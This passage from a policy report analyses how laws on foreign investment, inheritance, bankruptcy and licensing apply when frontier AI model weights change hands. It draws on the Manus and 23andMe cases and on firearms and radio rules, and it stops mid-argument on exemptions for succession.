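The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters for the business, and there is no fixed ownership percentage at which it begins. The committee can also review smaller investments in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, access to private technical information or a say in important decisions.

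The companies can file either a short declaration, which the committee assesses within 30 days, or a full notice. A full notice starts a 45-day review, which can lead to a 45-day investigation, with up to 15 more days in extraordinary circumstances. The President then has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. The process can therefore take up to 120 days after the committee accepts the notice, or longer if the companies withdraw and file again.

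This process can deal directly with how a company protects its weights, unlike an antitrust review. The committee could let the Japanese phone maker buy the lab on condition that the weights stayed on American servers and an approved security officer controlled access to them. These conditions would still bind the companies after the deal closed.

Filing is usually voluntary, but two kinds of deal must be filed at least 30 days before closing. In the first, a foreign government holds 49 percent or more of the buyer, and the buyer takes at least 25 percent of a company in one of the three sensitive categories. In the second, the American company makes, designs, tests or develops critical technology that would need a licence to be exported to the buyer, or to certain owners with 25 percent or more of the buyer. A party that fails to file can face a penalty of up to $5 million or the value of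 the deal, whichever is greater.

The loss of 4E091 matters most in the second situation. Items on the control list count as critical technology if the government controls them for regional stability, among other reasons. BIS gave regional stability as its reason for controlling frontier weights. Most licence exceptions, including the one for weights, also did not count in deciding whether a buyer had to file. The Japanese phone maker would therefore have had to file before buying a lab with covered weights, even though the lab could have sent it those weights without a licence. Certain investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are exempt from mandatory filing.

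Unlisted weights do not count as critical technology under this part of the law, so they no longer make a filing mandatory. A filing might still be mandatory if the lab has other listed technology, for instance because it designs advanced chips. A state-owned fund might also have to file if the lab holds sensitive data, such as health records on more than a million people. Otherwise, the phone maker can choose whether to file.

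Buyers of a well-known lab would often file anyway, because the committee can review a deal it has not cleared even after the deal closes. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 without the committee's approval. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up the related American business. A buyer of a small lab might risk not filing, and officials would then have to find the deal themselves.

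The committee reviews purchases of businesses, not ordinary sales of goods. If a foreign company bought one copy of the weights, with no staff, customers or contracts, the copy probably wouldn't count as a business. The export control that would have covered that sale has been withdrawn, so the buyer may be able to take the weights abroad without a licence or a review. A foreign company that buys the whole lab can face a review and permanent conditions even if the weights stay in the United States.

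### China and the Manus purchase

In December 2025, Meta acquired Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports, for about $2 billion. Manus reportedly relied on models from other developers, including Anthropic's Claude, so the deal was not a sale of frontier weights. Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it moved the business to Singapore in mid-2025 and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

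China's first response concerned exports. The commerce ministry announced an assessment on 8 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*). *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) describes an investigation into whether the deal had broken export control and technology transfer laws. In March, the authorities stopped two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China (The Decoder, *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*), which gave Beijing leverage over the company even though its headquarters were in Singapore.

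The final decision had a different legal basis. On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced that its office for foreign investment security reviews had prohibited foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. The one-sentence announcement, in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), cites only "laws and regulations". The office's role suggests that the decision was based on the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in effect since 2021, and *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) also treats them as the basis. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* notes that the agency chose the Measures over export controls and antitrust law.

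China therefore used a foreign investment review against the deal, though it seems to have been worried about losing technology. An export case would probably have required officials to identify a controlled technology that had left China without permission, perhaps during the move to Singapore. The investment review allowed them to cancel the whole purchase.

Chinese officials still needed authority over Manus, which was by then a Singapore company. CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction*, a Chinese legal analysis, argues that the review rules applied because the owners had moved a Chinese AI business offshore and then sold it to a foreigner. The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* gives a similar account, in which regulators looked at where engineers had developed the technology and how it had left the original Chinese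 company. Both accounts are partly guesswork, because the published decision contains no reasons. But The Next Web also reports that China has since adopted rules under which it claims authority over a deal because of where the technology originated. The United States made a comparable claim in its withdrawn rule, which covered foreign models trained on controlled chips.

O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that the deal had already closed and Meta had integrated Manus's operations. The companies still complied. On 11 August, Manus told users it was returning to independent operation, and China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) confirmed this the next day. Manus said it would delete some users' data generated since the acquisition on 29 December, and gave them until 23 August to back it up.

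It is unclear what Meta was required to do with the Manus technology it had already built into its products. Frontier weights would pose the same problem because deletion is hard to prove. A government could be sure that a foreign buyer kept no copy only if it acted before the buyer received the weights.

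## Death, bankruptcy and other transfers by operation of law

When an owner dies or goes bankrupt, a legal rule passes the property to someone else, often immediately and without anyone having to hand it over. Lawyers call this a transfer by operation of law. A government can stop a sale before the buyer receives the weights, but it can't prevent a death that triggers a transfer. Some mergers also transfer property this way, but the companies choose the date and can ask for permission first.

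Deaths and bankruptcies are awkward for a licensing regime because the new holder may not have time to apply before the transfer. Suppose a law made it a crime to hold frontier weights without a permit. If the holder died, the executor might be breaking the law the next day without having done anything. Officials could later refuse the executor a permit, but they couldn't return the weights to the previous owner. The law therefore has to say who may keep the weights until officials decide, and what that person may do with them. A reporting regime has less trouble because the new holder can file after the transfer.

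### Inheriting a model or a company

Individuals rarely own frontier weights, because training a model costs so much that only companies do it. But an individual might buy a failed lab's model cheaply. Suppose an investor buys one in her own name, keeps the only copy on a drive in her safe, and leaves everything to her son. When she dies, her executor takes charge of the drive, and the son receives it once the estate is settled. A rule based on ownership or possession would cover this. New York's RAISE Act wouldn't require anyone to file, because neither the investor nor her son trained the model.

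Someone is more likely to inherit control of a lab. Suppose a founder dies owning 60 percent of the voting shares in a private lab. The lab still owns the weights and the same engineers run them, so no transfer has occurred under a rule based on ownership or possession. But the executor can vote the founder's shares and replace the board. In New York, the lab would probably have to renew its disclosure statement, because its list of owners would have materially changed.

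If the founder's three children inherit equally, each gets 20 percent. That is below the 25 percent threshold in Dean Ball's draft statute, so none of them would control the lab on that basis alone. If the lab's shares traded publicly, its New York statement would have named the founder but would not name any of the children.

Some companies also give a founder's shares extra votes that end when the founder dies. Control can then move to other shareholders who inherited nothing. A rule about inheritance would not apply to this change, so it is safer to cover any change of control, whatever the cause, as the Atomic Energy Act does.

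### Firearms: the executor can wait, but the heir must qualify

American firearms law has dealt with inheritance for decades. For ordinary guns, section 922(a)(5) of title 18 generally forbids a private owner to transfer a gun to someone who lives in another state. It exempts guns that pass by will, or under the rules for people who die without one, if the heir's home state allows the heir to have the gun. A man in Texas can therefore leave his rifle to his daughter in Ohio, unless Ohio law bars her from owning it.

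The rules are stricter for machine guns, silencers and certain other weapons, which the government records in a central register. The U.S. Code (2010) defines a "transfer" of these weapons to include "selling, assigning, pledging, leasing, loaning, giving away, or otherwise disposing of" them. The definition covers loans and the use of a weapon as collateral, but it doesn't mention death.

A regulation, *Transfer Tax* (eCFR, 2026), fills that gap by letting an executor possess a dead person's registered gun during probate, the legal process of settling an estate, without this counting as a transfer. By the end of probate, the executor must apply to register the gun to the heir or another recipient. The application must include a death certificate, any will and proof of the executor's authority. The heir can't take the gun until the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF)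 approves, and the ATF must refuse if the heir's possession would be illegal.

The form calls this a "tax exempt" transfer, and the exemption covers only the tax. On 1 January 2026, a tax cut that Congress passed in 2025 lowered the transfer tax to $0 for all registered weapons except machine guns and destructive devices such as grenades, so the exemption now saves money only on those two categories.

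The ATF's approach would suit weights fairly well, except that it has no fixed deadline, and probate can take years. During that time, an executor could leave the model on a badly protected server or, unlike with a gun, copy it in an afternoon. An AI rule could let executors store the weights but not run or copy them, and require them to notify the authority within days.

Trusts were a weak point in the firearms rules. A trust can own a registered gun, and if one trustee dies, the others can keep the gun without a transfer. Until a 2016 rule took effect, people who applied through a trust avoided the fingerprints and photographs that the ATF required from individuals. The trust must now submit complete copies of its governing documents, and both fingerprints and photographs for every "responsible person", roughly anyone with power to direct the trust and handle its guns.

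The ATF collects information about a trust's trustees when the trust applies for a gun, but the transfer rules don't require a new application when the trust later replaces a trustee. A licence for an AI company would have the same problem if officials checked its directors and security staff only once, because everyone they had checked could leave while the company kept the weights.

### Radio licences: apply after the event

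Companies generally need the Federal Communications Commission's consent before transferring a radio licence. Since nobody can get consent before an unexpected death, the commission lets successors apply afterwards.

The broadcast rule covers the death or legal disability of an individual licence holder, a member of a partnership, or a person who directly or indirectly controls a licensed corporation. According to CustomsMobile's *Application for involuntary assignment of license or transfer of control* (2026), a copy of the rule, someone must notify the commission promptly in writing. An application for consent must follow within 30 days of the death or disability and propose a successor who is qualified under the local law on estates. The official Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives the same 30-day period. For satellite stations, the deadline for an involuntary transfer of control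 is only 10 days from the event, according to a copy of that rule on FindLaw. For wireless licences, section 1.948 of the commission's rules also allows an application after the event.

The broadcast rule would cover the founder who died owning 60 percent of a lab, even though the lab would still hold the licence. The immediate notice would matter more for AI than the 30-day application, because an AI authority might be unable to tell whether a rejected heir had kept a copy of the weights. If the commission rejects a successor to a radio licence, it can withdraw the right to broadcast, and outsiders can detect a station that keeps transmitting.

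Some radio rules ban early transfers of a licence but exempt involuntary ones. Companies that got certain licences without an auction can't transfer them before building the station, but FindLaw (2025) lists an exception for bankruptcy, death and legal disability. Syfert's *47 C.F.R. § 24.839* has a similar exception for court-appointed bankruptcy trustees, receivers in foreclosure cases and people who succeed a dead or disabled licence holder, provided the applicant asks for a waiver. In both cases, the commission still has to consent to the new holder.

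### What happens when a lab goes bankrupt

When an AI lab files for bankruptcy, the filing creates a legal "estate" that includes nearly everything the lab owns, including its weights. Section 541(c) of the Bankruptcy Code brings property into the estate despite laws that restrict its transfer, so a ban on transferring weights without approval couldn't keep them out.

The kind of bankruptcy determines who controls the weights. Under Chapter 11, the lab's management normally stays in charge while it tries to reorganise or sell the business, so the weights may stay on the same servers. Under Chapter 7, a trustee takes control and sells the lab's property to pay its creditors. The trustee may be a lawyer who has never managed a secure data centre, and the lab's security engineers may already have left.

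Under 28 U.S.C. section 959(b), a trustee, or a bankrupt company running its own case, must manage and operate the company's property according to valid state laws. A bankrupt lab that keeps its chatbot online in New York must therefore keep reporting safety incidents and following its safety framework.

The duties are less certain once the chatbot is offline. Courts have held that section 959(b) doesn't apply to a company that is liquidating its business. The RAISE Act lists "storage" among the activities that can create catastrophic risk, but it requires a disclosure statement only from large developers that develop, deploy or operate a model. A trustee who only stored the weights could argue that the lab no longer needed a disclosure statement.

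The lab could also lose its status as a large developer just when it had the least money to spend on security. If it earned $600 million in 2027 but only $200 million in 2028, it would fall below New York's $500 million threshold on 1 January 2029. From then on, it would not need a safety framework, and the Attorney General could not seek the Act's fines for new violations.

Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the debtor, with an exception for governments enforcing regulatory laws. Governments generally can't use this exception to collect money, and companies may dispute whether it applies. In June 2026, a bankruptcy judge was deciding whether California could pursue the company formerly known as 23andMe over a data breach, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Bankruptcy Judge to Rule on California Data Breach Suit* (2026).

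If the lab decides to sell its model, it will probably use section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. The lab proposes rules for an auction, chooses the winning bid and asks the court to approve the sale. Judges usually defer to the lab's business judgement, and the buyer can get the model free of old debts and lenders' claims. Creditors want the highest price, so the lab has little reason to prefer a lower bidder with better security unless the law requires it.

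### The sale of 23andMe's genetic data

The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in March 2025. It had about 13 million customers and faced claims over a 2023 breach that exposed the personal data of about 7 million people. Like model weights, its genetic data were easy to copy, valuable to a buyer and potentially harmful in the wrong hands.

Seven bidders took part in 23andMe's bankruptcy auction, which began at $52 million, according to *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri). The drug company Regeneron won with $256 million. TTAM, a nonprofit set up by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, was the backup bidder at $146 million. TTAM then offered $305 million, and 23andMe held another round on 13 June. Regeneron didn't raise its bid, so TTAM won.

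More than 30 states and the District of Columbia initially objected to the sale of 23andMe. Regeneron had promised to keep the company's privacy policies, but states argued that genetic information was fundamentally different from the property companies usually sell in bankruptcy, according to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025). Many states later settled or stopped opposing the sale to TTAM, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to oppose it. Their laws required genetic testing companies to get each customer's separate consent before transferring genetic data to another person or, in California, a "third party". A court-appointed privacy ombudsman also recommended asking every customer for consent, whether or not the law required it.

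23andMe argued that the Bankruptcy Code overrode these state laws because its privacy policy allowed a sale. Judge Brian Walsh disagreed. He held that a bankrupt company generally has to obey ordinary restrictions on transferring its property, and noted that otherwise a trustee could ignore laws on selling firearms, human organs or controlled drugs. The question was new, and other courts don't have to follow him, but his reasoning suggests that a state law requiring approval for every sale of frontier weights would also apply in bankruptcy.

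Such a law would be more likely to hold up, however, if it applied to solvent and bankrupt sellers alike. Section 363(l) overrides laws that take away or change a company's interest in its property because the company is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy. It would probably override a state law that revoked a lab's rights to its model as soon as the lab went bankrupt.

The states won the argument about bankruptcy law but lost the case because of how 23andMe structured the sale. The company planned to move its data and other assets into a new subsidiary, then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Judge Walsh accepted that the first step was a transfer, even if no file moved. But he held that a wholly owned subsidiary wasn't a separate "person" or "third party" for this purpose, because the opposite reading would prevent testing companies from reorganising even to improve security. He added that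 some transfers within a corporate group would not be protected, such as one to an affiliate that sold drugs. The second step was a sale of the subsidiary's shares, which the state laws didn't regulate.

As a fallback, the parties could also have made TTAM the owner of the original company through a reorganisation plan, leaving the data where it was. The company estimated that this would take months and cost at least $20 million, and TTAM's extra privacy commitments wouldn't have applied. The fallback weakened the case for requiring consent, because the parties would probably have used it instead. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe’s Genetic Data Sale Shifts Privacy Scrutiny to Buyer* (2025) describes the result as exposing loopholes in privacy law.

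TTAM agreed to permanently honor customers' rights to delete their data and withdraw from research. It also promised not to share personal information with insurers, to accept limits on future sales and mergers, and to create a privacy advisory board within 90 days. It would offer jobs to all of 23andMe's employees, and the same small group would still have access to the data. Customers could delete their accounts before the sale closed, and about 1.9 million had done so by the hearing.

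Judge Walsh approved the sale on 27 June 2025, largely because the business would continue with the same staff, security practices and policies. He declined to require TTAM to act in customers' best interests, as the ombudsman had suggested, because the court had no system to define or enforce this duty. A judge asked to supervise the security of frontier weights would have the same difficulty, so legislators would do better to put detailed security conditions in a statute and name an authority to enforce them.

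Judge Walsh shortened the pause before the sale could close from the usual 14 days to 10. According to White and Williams' *23andMe Sale Update*, a district court then paused the sale for three days, refused on 10 July to extend the pause, and gave California one more day to go to the Eighth Circuit. The Eighth Circuit refused to intervene, and the sale closed. California dropped its Eighth Circuit appeal in August (Bloomberg Law, *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe’s Genetic Data Asset Sale*, 2025), but in September it was still asking a district judge to undo the sale (Geoghegan, *23andMe's Ch. 11 Sale Flouted State Privacy Law, Calif. Says*, 2025).

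Winning in court after closing would help the authority much less in a sale of weights. A court could order the buyer to return the model, but it would have to trust the buyer not to have kept a copy. The authority would need to act before closing, and it might have only ten days after the judge approves the sale.

The authority enforcing an AI law might not know that a bankrupt lab was selling its weights. The ombudsman in bankruptcy law deals with personal information, so a lab's customer records might lead the court to appoint one, but its weights wouldn't. When the genetic testing company Invitae sold its data through bankruptcy in 2024, nobody objected on privacy grounds or asked for an ombudsman. An AI law could require a bankrupt lab to notify the authority when it proposed an auction, while there was still time to check the bidders.

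Under the RAISE Act, the parties to a bankruptcy sale could keep or lose a frontier developer's duties by choosing between two structures that give the buyer the same model. Suppose a bankrupt lab followed the 23andMe structure, moving its model into a new subsidiary and selling the subsidiary to a retailer that had trained nothing. The lab would have to renew its disclosure statement, but the subsidiary, like the retailer, probably wouldn't be a frontier developer. If the retailer instead acquired the original lab through a reorganisation plan, the company that trained the model would still own it and owe the duties.

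### Lenders and court orders

A lab might borrow money using its weights as collateral. The lender doesn't need a copy, because it can protect its claim with a contract and a public filing. The lab still owns the weights and runs the model, so the loan wouldn't be a transfer under a rule based on ownership or possession. If the lab stops paying, the lender can usually sell the weights or, in some cases, keep them. But it can't physically seize a file, so it would need help from the lab or its cloud provider, or a court order.

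Firearms law counts pledging as a transfer, so under the same rule a lab would need approval when it pledged its weights for a loan. Officials could then check the lender before any default, but many loans would need approval even though the lender never took the collateral. For weights, the lab could instead notify officials when it signed the loan, and the lender could wait for approval before taking a copy or selling the model.

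Bankruptcy would normally stop a lender from seizing weights held as collateral. The lender could still bid for them at auction, usually counting the money it is owed towards the price, and could end up owning a model without the staff to protect it. If the collateral was the lab's shares instead, the lender could gain control of the lab without getting title to the weights, so only a rule covering changes of control would apply.

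Courts can also order a lab to hand over weights. In a copyright case, for example, the other side's experts might want to examine the model. The judge could require them to use the lab's own machines, to avoid creating another copy. In New York, this access probably wouldn't count as deployment if its main purpose was to evaluate the model.

An order to deliver the model permanently would be harder to handle. Suppose a court decides that a former business partner owns the weights and orders the lab to send them. Under a licensing regime, the lab might have to choose between disobeying the court and delivering weights to someone without a permit. A statute could prevent this by having a neutral custodian hold the weights until the partner qualified for a permit. New York's ownership clause might not apply, because if the court found that the partner had owned the model all along, ownership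 was never "transferred".

### Dissolution with no successor

A lab can also close without finding a buyer. After paying its debts, a dissolved company normally distributes any remaining property to its shareholders. An old model may have so little commercial value that nobody wants it, even if it could still help someone make a weapon. Copies might remain on forgotten backup drives, and on rented servers until the provider deletes them for non-payment.

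In a bankruptcy, the trustee can abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. The property then usually goes back to the bankrupt company, which may have no staff left. The Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), a case about a site contaminated with toxic waste oil. It held that a trustee couldn't abandon property in breach of a state law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards. A state might make the same argument about a model with proven dangerous abilities, but it would first need a law on how to store or dispose of weights.

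The RAISE Act has no such rule. A lab that has closed no longer needs a current disclosure statement, so the state would have only the last one filed and contacts who might not respond. An AI law could require a final filing in which the lab named a custodian or certified that it had deleted every copy. Officials couldn't fully verify a deletion, but they would know who had certified it. The lab would also need to set aside money for the work, much as nuclear licensees must show they can pay to dismantle their plants.

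### When a government takes the weights

A government might buy a frontier model, rescue a failing lab or seize the weights in an emergency. The RAISE Act wasn't written for these cases. It defines a "person" as an individual, a company or similar body, or "any other nongovernmental organization". Only a person can be a frontier developer, so a government agency wouldn't become one even if it trained the model further with more than 10^26 operations. The daily penalty for operating without a disclosure statement also applies only to a "person".

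If a federal agency took the weights, the lab would still have to renew its statement as long as it needed one, because the ownership clause applies regardless of who receives the model, but the statement wouldn't have to name the agency. If the lab had to delete its own copies, there might be nobody with a clear duty to report a later accident. New York probably couldn't do much about this, because the Constitution limits a state's power to regulate federal agencies. But the exclusion also covers foreign ministries and New York's own agencies.

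It is less clear whether the definition covers state-owned companies. The terms "company" and "corporation" would seem to cover one owned by a foreign government, but the word "other" in "other nongovernmental organization" suggests that every body on the list is supposed to be nongovernmental.

If a government bought only part of a private lab, the lab would remain a frontier developer. It would probably have to list the government if the stake was 5 percent or more, because the list of current owners covers "persons or entities". The list of former owners covers only "persons", so the lab could leave the government out of its next statement once the government had sold its shares.

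Firearms law requires better records of transfers. Transfers of registered guns to federal, state and local agencies are tax-free but normally require an approved application. When an agency transfers a gun to a private individual, that person must provide fingerprints and a photograph. In New York, by contrast, a private company that had never trained a model might be able to buy a frontier model from a government agency without either side filing anything.

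## The arguments for and against exempting succession

Writers on AI policy have argued at length about licences and registers but seem to have said little about mergers, deaths and bankruptcies. The fullest arguments about exempting these events come from American radio licensing and from Britain's screening of takeovers for national security risks. These arguments need some adapting for model weights because, unlike with a radio licence, copies of the weights can remain after permission to hold them is cancelled.

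An exemption can remove the need for approval, the need for notice, or both. Most of the arguments support only one of these.

### Same staff, same servers

In 1998 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to approve transfers of radio licences, stopped requiring wireless phone companies to get advance approval for "pro forma" changes, which leave the same people in ultimate control. The FCC reasoned in *Public Mobile Radio Services, Personal Communications Services, Wireless Communications Services* (1998) that officials had already vetted whoever kept control, so the only purpose of reviewing hundreds of these applications a year was to check that ultimate control had not changed.

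Adapted to model weights, the argument would be:

1. Officials review a transfer to find out whether the weights will end up with someone less careful.
2. In a merger or share sale, the same engineers usually keep running the model on the same servers, with the same safeguards.
3. A review would therefore rarely find a problem, so the law should exempt these deals.

The FCC exempted deals that left control unchanged. That is a stronger reason for an exemption than the fact that a lab's engineers and servers may well stay the same on the day a deal closes. The FCC still required approval when someone new acquired half the voting shares or gained control in another way, such as through the power to appoint most of the board. Its reasoning would support an exemption for a lab that adds a holding company, but not for a lab that a rival buys.

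Supporters of a wider exemption could reply that it should depend directly on whether the staff and servers stay in place. A buyer could certify that it would keep the lab's security team and servers for a year, and would need approval only if it wanted to replace them sooner. This is sensible, but officials can't hold a buyer to that promise if they don't know about the purchase. The exemption could therefore remove the need for approval while still requiring the buyer to notify officials.

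The FCC still required companies to report a pro forma change within 30 days and to certify that the change, together with all their earlier pro forma changes, hadn't shifted ultimate control. Without this certification, a company could have handed over control in several small steps.

Britain has been slower to exempt reorganisations. Its National Security and Investment Act requires advance approval for many acquisitions, including some within a single corporate group. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2024), a response to businesses' comments, said ministers wanted to assess the risks before deciding on an exemption. In July 2025 they announced an exemption for certain reorganisations, but these were still covered by the Act in April 2026, according to Cripps' *Why that group restructuring might not be as straightforward as you think* (2026).

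The argument against an exemption concerns what a new owner may do after the deal closes:

1. A new owner can cut the security budget, replace the staff or publish the weights, even if the lab's staff and servers were the same on the first day.
2. Some of these decisions can't be reversed.
3. Officials can prevent irreversible harm only if they examine the new owner before it takes control.

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible transfer, since nobody can undo it (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that frontier models should need government approval, argues that access to a model's weights is functionally equivalent to having trained the model. It is mainly concerned with theft by a foreign state, but a lawful buyer gets the same capabilities. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and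 Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. If the developer's conduct matters that much, then who runs the developer presumably matters too, though that last step is this report's inference.

But the old owner could have made the same decisions. According to DLA Piper, California's law gives a large developer that materially changes its safety framework 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, but doesn't define a material change. The text of the FRONTIER Act published by the U.S. House of Representatives also allows 30 days for the explanation. A lab could weaken its safeguards under these rules without changing hands, so it may seem arbitrary to examine only new owners.

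Under a licensing regime, a good reply to this objection is that officials examined the old owner, and a merger shouldn't let the new one avoid examination. Under a reporting regime, the objection succeeds because nobody approved the old owner either. The risk of a bad owner is therefore a reason not to exempt mergers from licensing, but it doesn't show that a reporting regime should require approval. It does support requiring notice before a merger closes under either regime, because the new owner could publish the weights before a later notice was due.

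### Reviews by other authorities

Another argument for an exemption is that large deals already face enough review. This is a reconstruction too:

1. Competition and investment authorities review large acquisitions before they close.
2. They can block a dangerous deal or attach conditions to it.
3. A second review would cost the parties time and money and would rarely find a problem that the first had missed.
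4. AI law should therefore exempt deals that another authority reviews.

The argument is strongest in Britain, where AI is one of 17 sectors in which buyers, including British ones, generally need approval before taking over a company. Companies sent in 1,143 notifications in 2024–25, according to the UK government's *National security powers to be updated to reduce the burden on businesses*. Of the notified deals they reviewed, officials called in 4.5 percent for further assessment. They issued 17 final orders that year, of which 16 allowed a deal with conditions and one required the buyer to sell what it had acquired.

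But many transfers of weights don't get such a review. In the United States, premerger review doesn't cover low-priced sales, and investment screening covers only foreign buyers. Britain plans to narrow the AI category of its mandatory notification rules to companies that create or modify AI systems, according to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). A buyer who took over a retailer that had bought a frontier model and ran it unchanged might not have to notify anyone under that category, even though the buyer would gain control of the weights.

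Lawmakers could fix this by exempting only deals that another authority has actually reviewed. That leaves a second problem, which can also be set out as an argument:

1. Competition officials study a deal's effect on competition, and investment officials study its effect on national security.
2. Neither group has to test whether the buyer can keep model weights safe.
3. Their approval is therefore no evidence that the buyer is fit to hold weights.

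This conclusion is too strong for Britain. Officials there can impose conditions on deals that could harm national security, and in rare cases can block or unwind them, according to the UK government's *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition*. Poor protection of frontier weights could cause such harm. Officials evidently consider more than whether a buyer is foreign, since more of the 17 final orders involved buyers associated with Britain than with any other country.

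Even so, British officials can consider a buyer's security without a standard for what counts as adequate. An AI authority could supply that standard. To avoid a second review, it could send its questions to the investment officials and accept their answers. An exemption from approval would then apply only when officials had checked how the buyer planned to protect the weights.

There is little reason to exempt the same deals from notice, because the parties have already prepared their papers for another authority and could send the AI authority a copy with almost no extra work.

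### Heirs and trustees

British law has already had trouble with people who gain control of a company through someone else's insolvency. If a bankrupt person owned more than 25 percent of a covered company, the shares pass to the trustee on appointment, which may trigger a duty to notify the government, according to the law firm Blake Morgan. TLT's *National Security and Investment Act*, another law firm's guide, warns that clearance may be necessary before the appointment of a liquidator, receiver or trustee. An exemption would avoid this:

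1. Nobody can seek approval before an unexpected death, and a trustee may have to take charge on the day of appointment.
2. The law shouldn't make someone an offender because of an event that they neither caused nor could have prevented.
3. The law should therefore exempt transfers caused by death or insolvency.

The UK government accepted a version of this argument in the case of liquidators, who sell a failed company's property and close it down. A quarter of the 110 respondents to its call for evidence supported an exemption. They argued that the duty could harm companies in distress, and that it was inconsistent to apply it to liquidators when administrators, who have the same type of control, were already exempt. The government promised the exemption in April 2024. More than a year later, the accountants' body ICAEW was still urging it to act. The law firm Freshfields noted that the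 plan left out receivers.

For model weights, this argument justifies an exemption only from prior approval. It would be unfair to punish an executor for failing to apply before a death, but the executor can fairly be asked to file a form afterwards. The FCC, for example, gives the new holder of a wireless licence 30 days to file after an involuntary transfer.

Someone can still miss a fixed deadline because they don't know what they have received. An executor might leave an unlabelled drive in a safe for months. A bankruptcy trustee may have the same problem. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that a bankrupt company's code and data may be mixed with licensed components, including model weights, which makes it hard to tell what belongs to the estate. The notice period should therefore start when the new holder learns, or should have learned, that they have the weights. The first notice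 could be a few lines long, with the details to follow.

With these changes, heirs and trustees need an exemption from prior approval and prior notice, but not from later notice. The exemption shouldn't extend to anyone who buys the weights from them. While the British Act was still a bill, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner warned that, despite the protection for administrators, a later sale would still be void if the buyer had failed to notify. This distinction makes sense for weights because a buyer, unlike an executor, chooses to receive them.

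### The cost of delay

A failed AI company's most valuable assets often include its model weights, and they can be hard to sell, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. This suggests an economic argument for an exemption, again partly reconstructed:

1. A failing lab loses staff, customers and money while it waits for approval to sell its model.
2. The model also loses value as competitors release better ones.
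3. Investors and lenders who expect a slow sale will provide less money in the first place.
4. The law should therefore exempt the sale of failing labs, and perhaps acquisitions in general.

Waiting for clearance is expensive. British officials clear most deals within 30 working days, or about six weeks. A lab that spends $20 million a month on staff and computing would spend roughly $28 million in that time.

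The effect on investment is less certain. In the covered sectors, the UK requires approval when a lender automatically gains voting rights in a company that defaults on a loan. When the government asked about this requirement, 12 percent of the 110 respondents (about 13) said it had affected their approach to lending or created uncertainty, while 14 percent (about 15) said it hadn't affected their ability to get loans or enforce the terms. The government had also received very few notifications of such transfers, and decided not to exempt them.

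The survey is weak evidence because the sample was small and 41 percent of the responses came from law firms. It would also miss companies that never got a loan because lenders were deterred. But it gives no sign that the duty to get approval has caused serious damage.

Lawmakers can also reduce the delay without removing the review. They could give the authority a fixed deadline and let it examine bidders during the auction instead of waiting for a winner. Temporary permission to keep the model running would help the lab keep its customers.

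If model weights leaked during a rushed sale, they could lose much of the value that selling quickly was supposed to preserve. This is because weights are commonly protected, if at all, as trade secrets, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. But a long delay is also bad for security, because the engineers who protect the weights may leave a lab that can't promise to pay them.

The harm from delay therefore supports a quick decision or temporary permission. It supports an exemption from approval only if the authority can't decide in time. It doesn't support an exemption from giving notice, because a form like the one American defence companies file takes about two hours and doesn't delay the sale.

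### An accurate register

Several AI policy writers have proposed national registers of large models. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) called registration the first step to understanding these models and argued that the public knew too little about who might be responsible for them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) set out a detailed design for a register that would help governments monitor models and enforce rules. It compared the register to company registration, which requires a company to name someone who can receive legal papers on its behalf.

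Applying this reasoning to succession gives an argument against exemption:

1. A register helps officials only if it names the current holder of the weights.
2. If a merger or inheritance is exempt from notice, the register will keep naming the old holder.
3. Accidents and thefts are more likely around a handover, when new people are learning the systems and extra copies may exist.
4. The exemption would therefore make the register wrong when officials are most likely to need it.

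A critic could answer that regular updates would correct the register anyway. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers check their entries twice a year, so a wrong entry would last six months at most and about three months on average.

But even three months is a long time when a company has 72 hours to report a serious incident. A lab that disappears in a merger also can't make its regular updates, and a buyer that has never trained a model may not have an entry to update. In 1998 some companies asked the FCC to let them report pro forma changes once a year, but the FCC refused because its public records would "quickly become outdated".

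This is a strong argument against any exemption from notice, but it has no bearing on approval. McKernon and colleagues recommend a register without licensing requirements. They would enforce it with fines based on a developer's turnover and a requirement that companies using a frontier model check that it is registered. That requirement would help after a merger, because customers would notice if the register still named a company that no longer existed.

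### Deals designed to fit the exemption

An exemption might also encourage companies to change the form of a deal:

1. An exemption for succession has to describe the events it covers, such as mergers or sales by a trustee.
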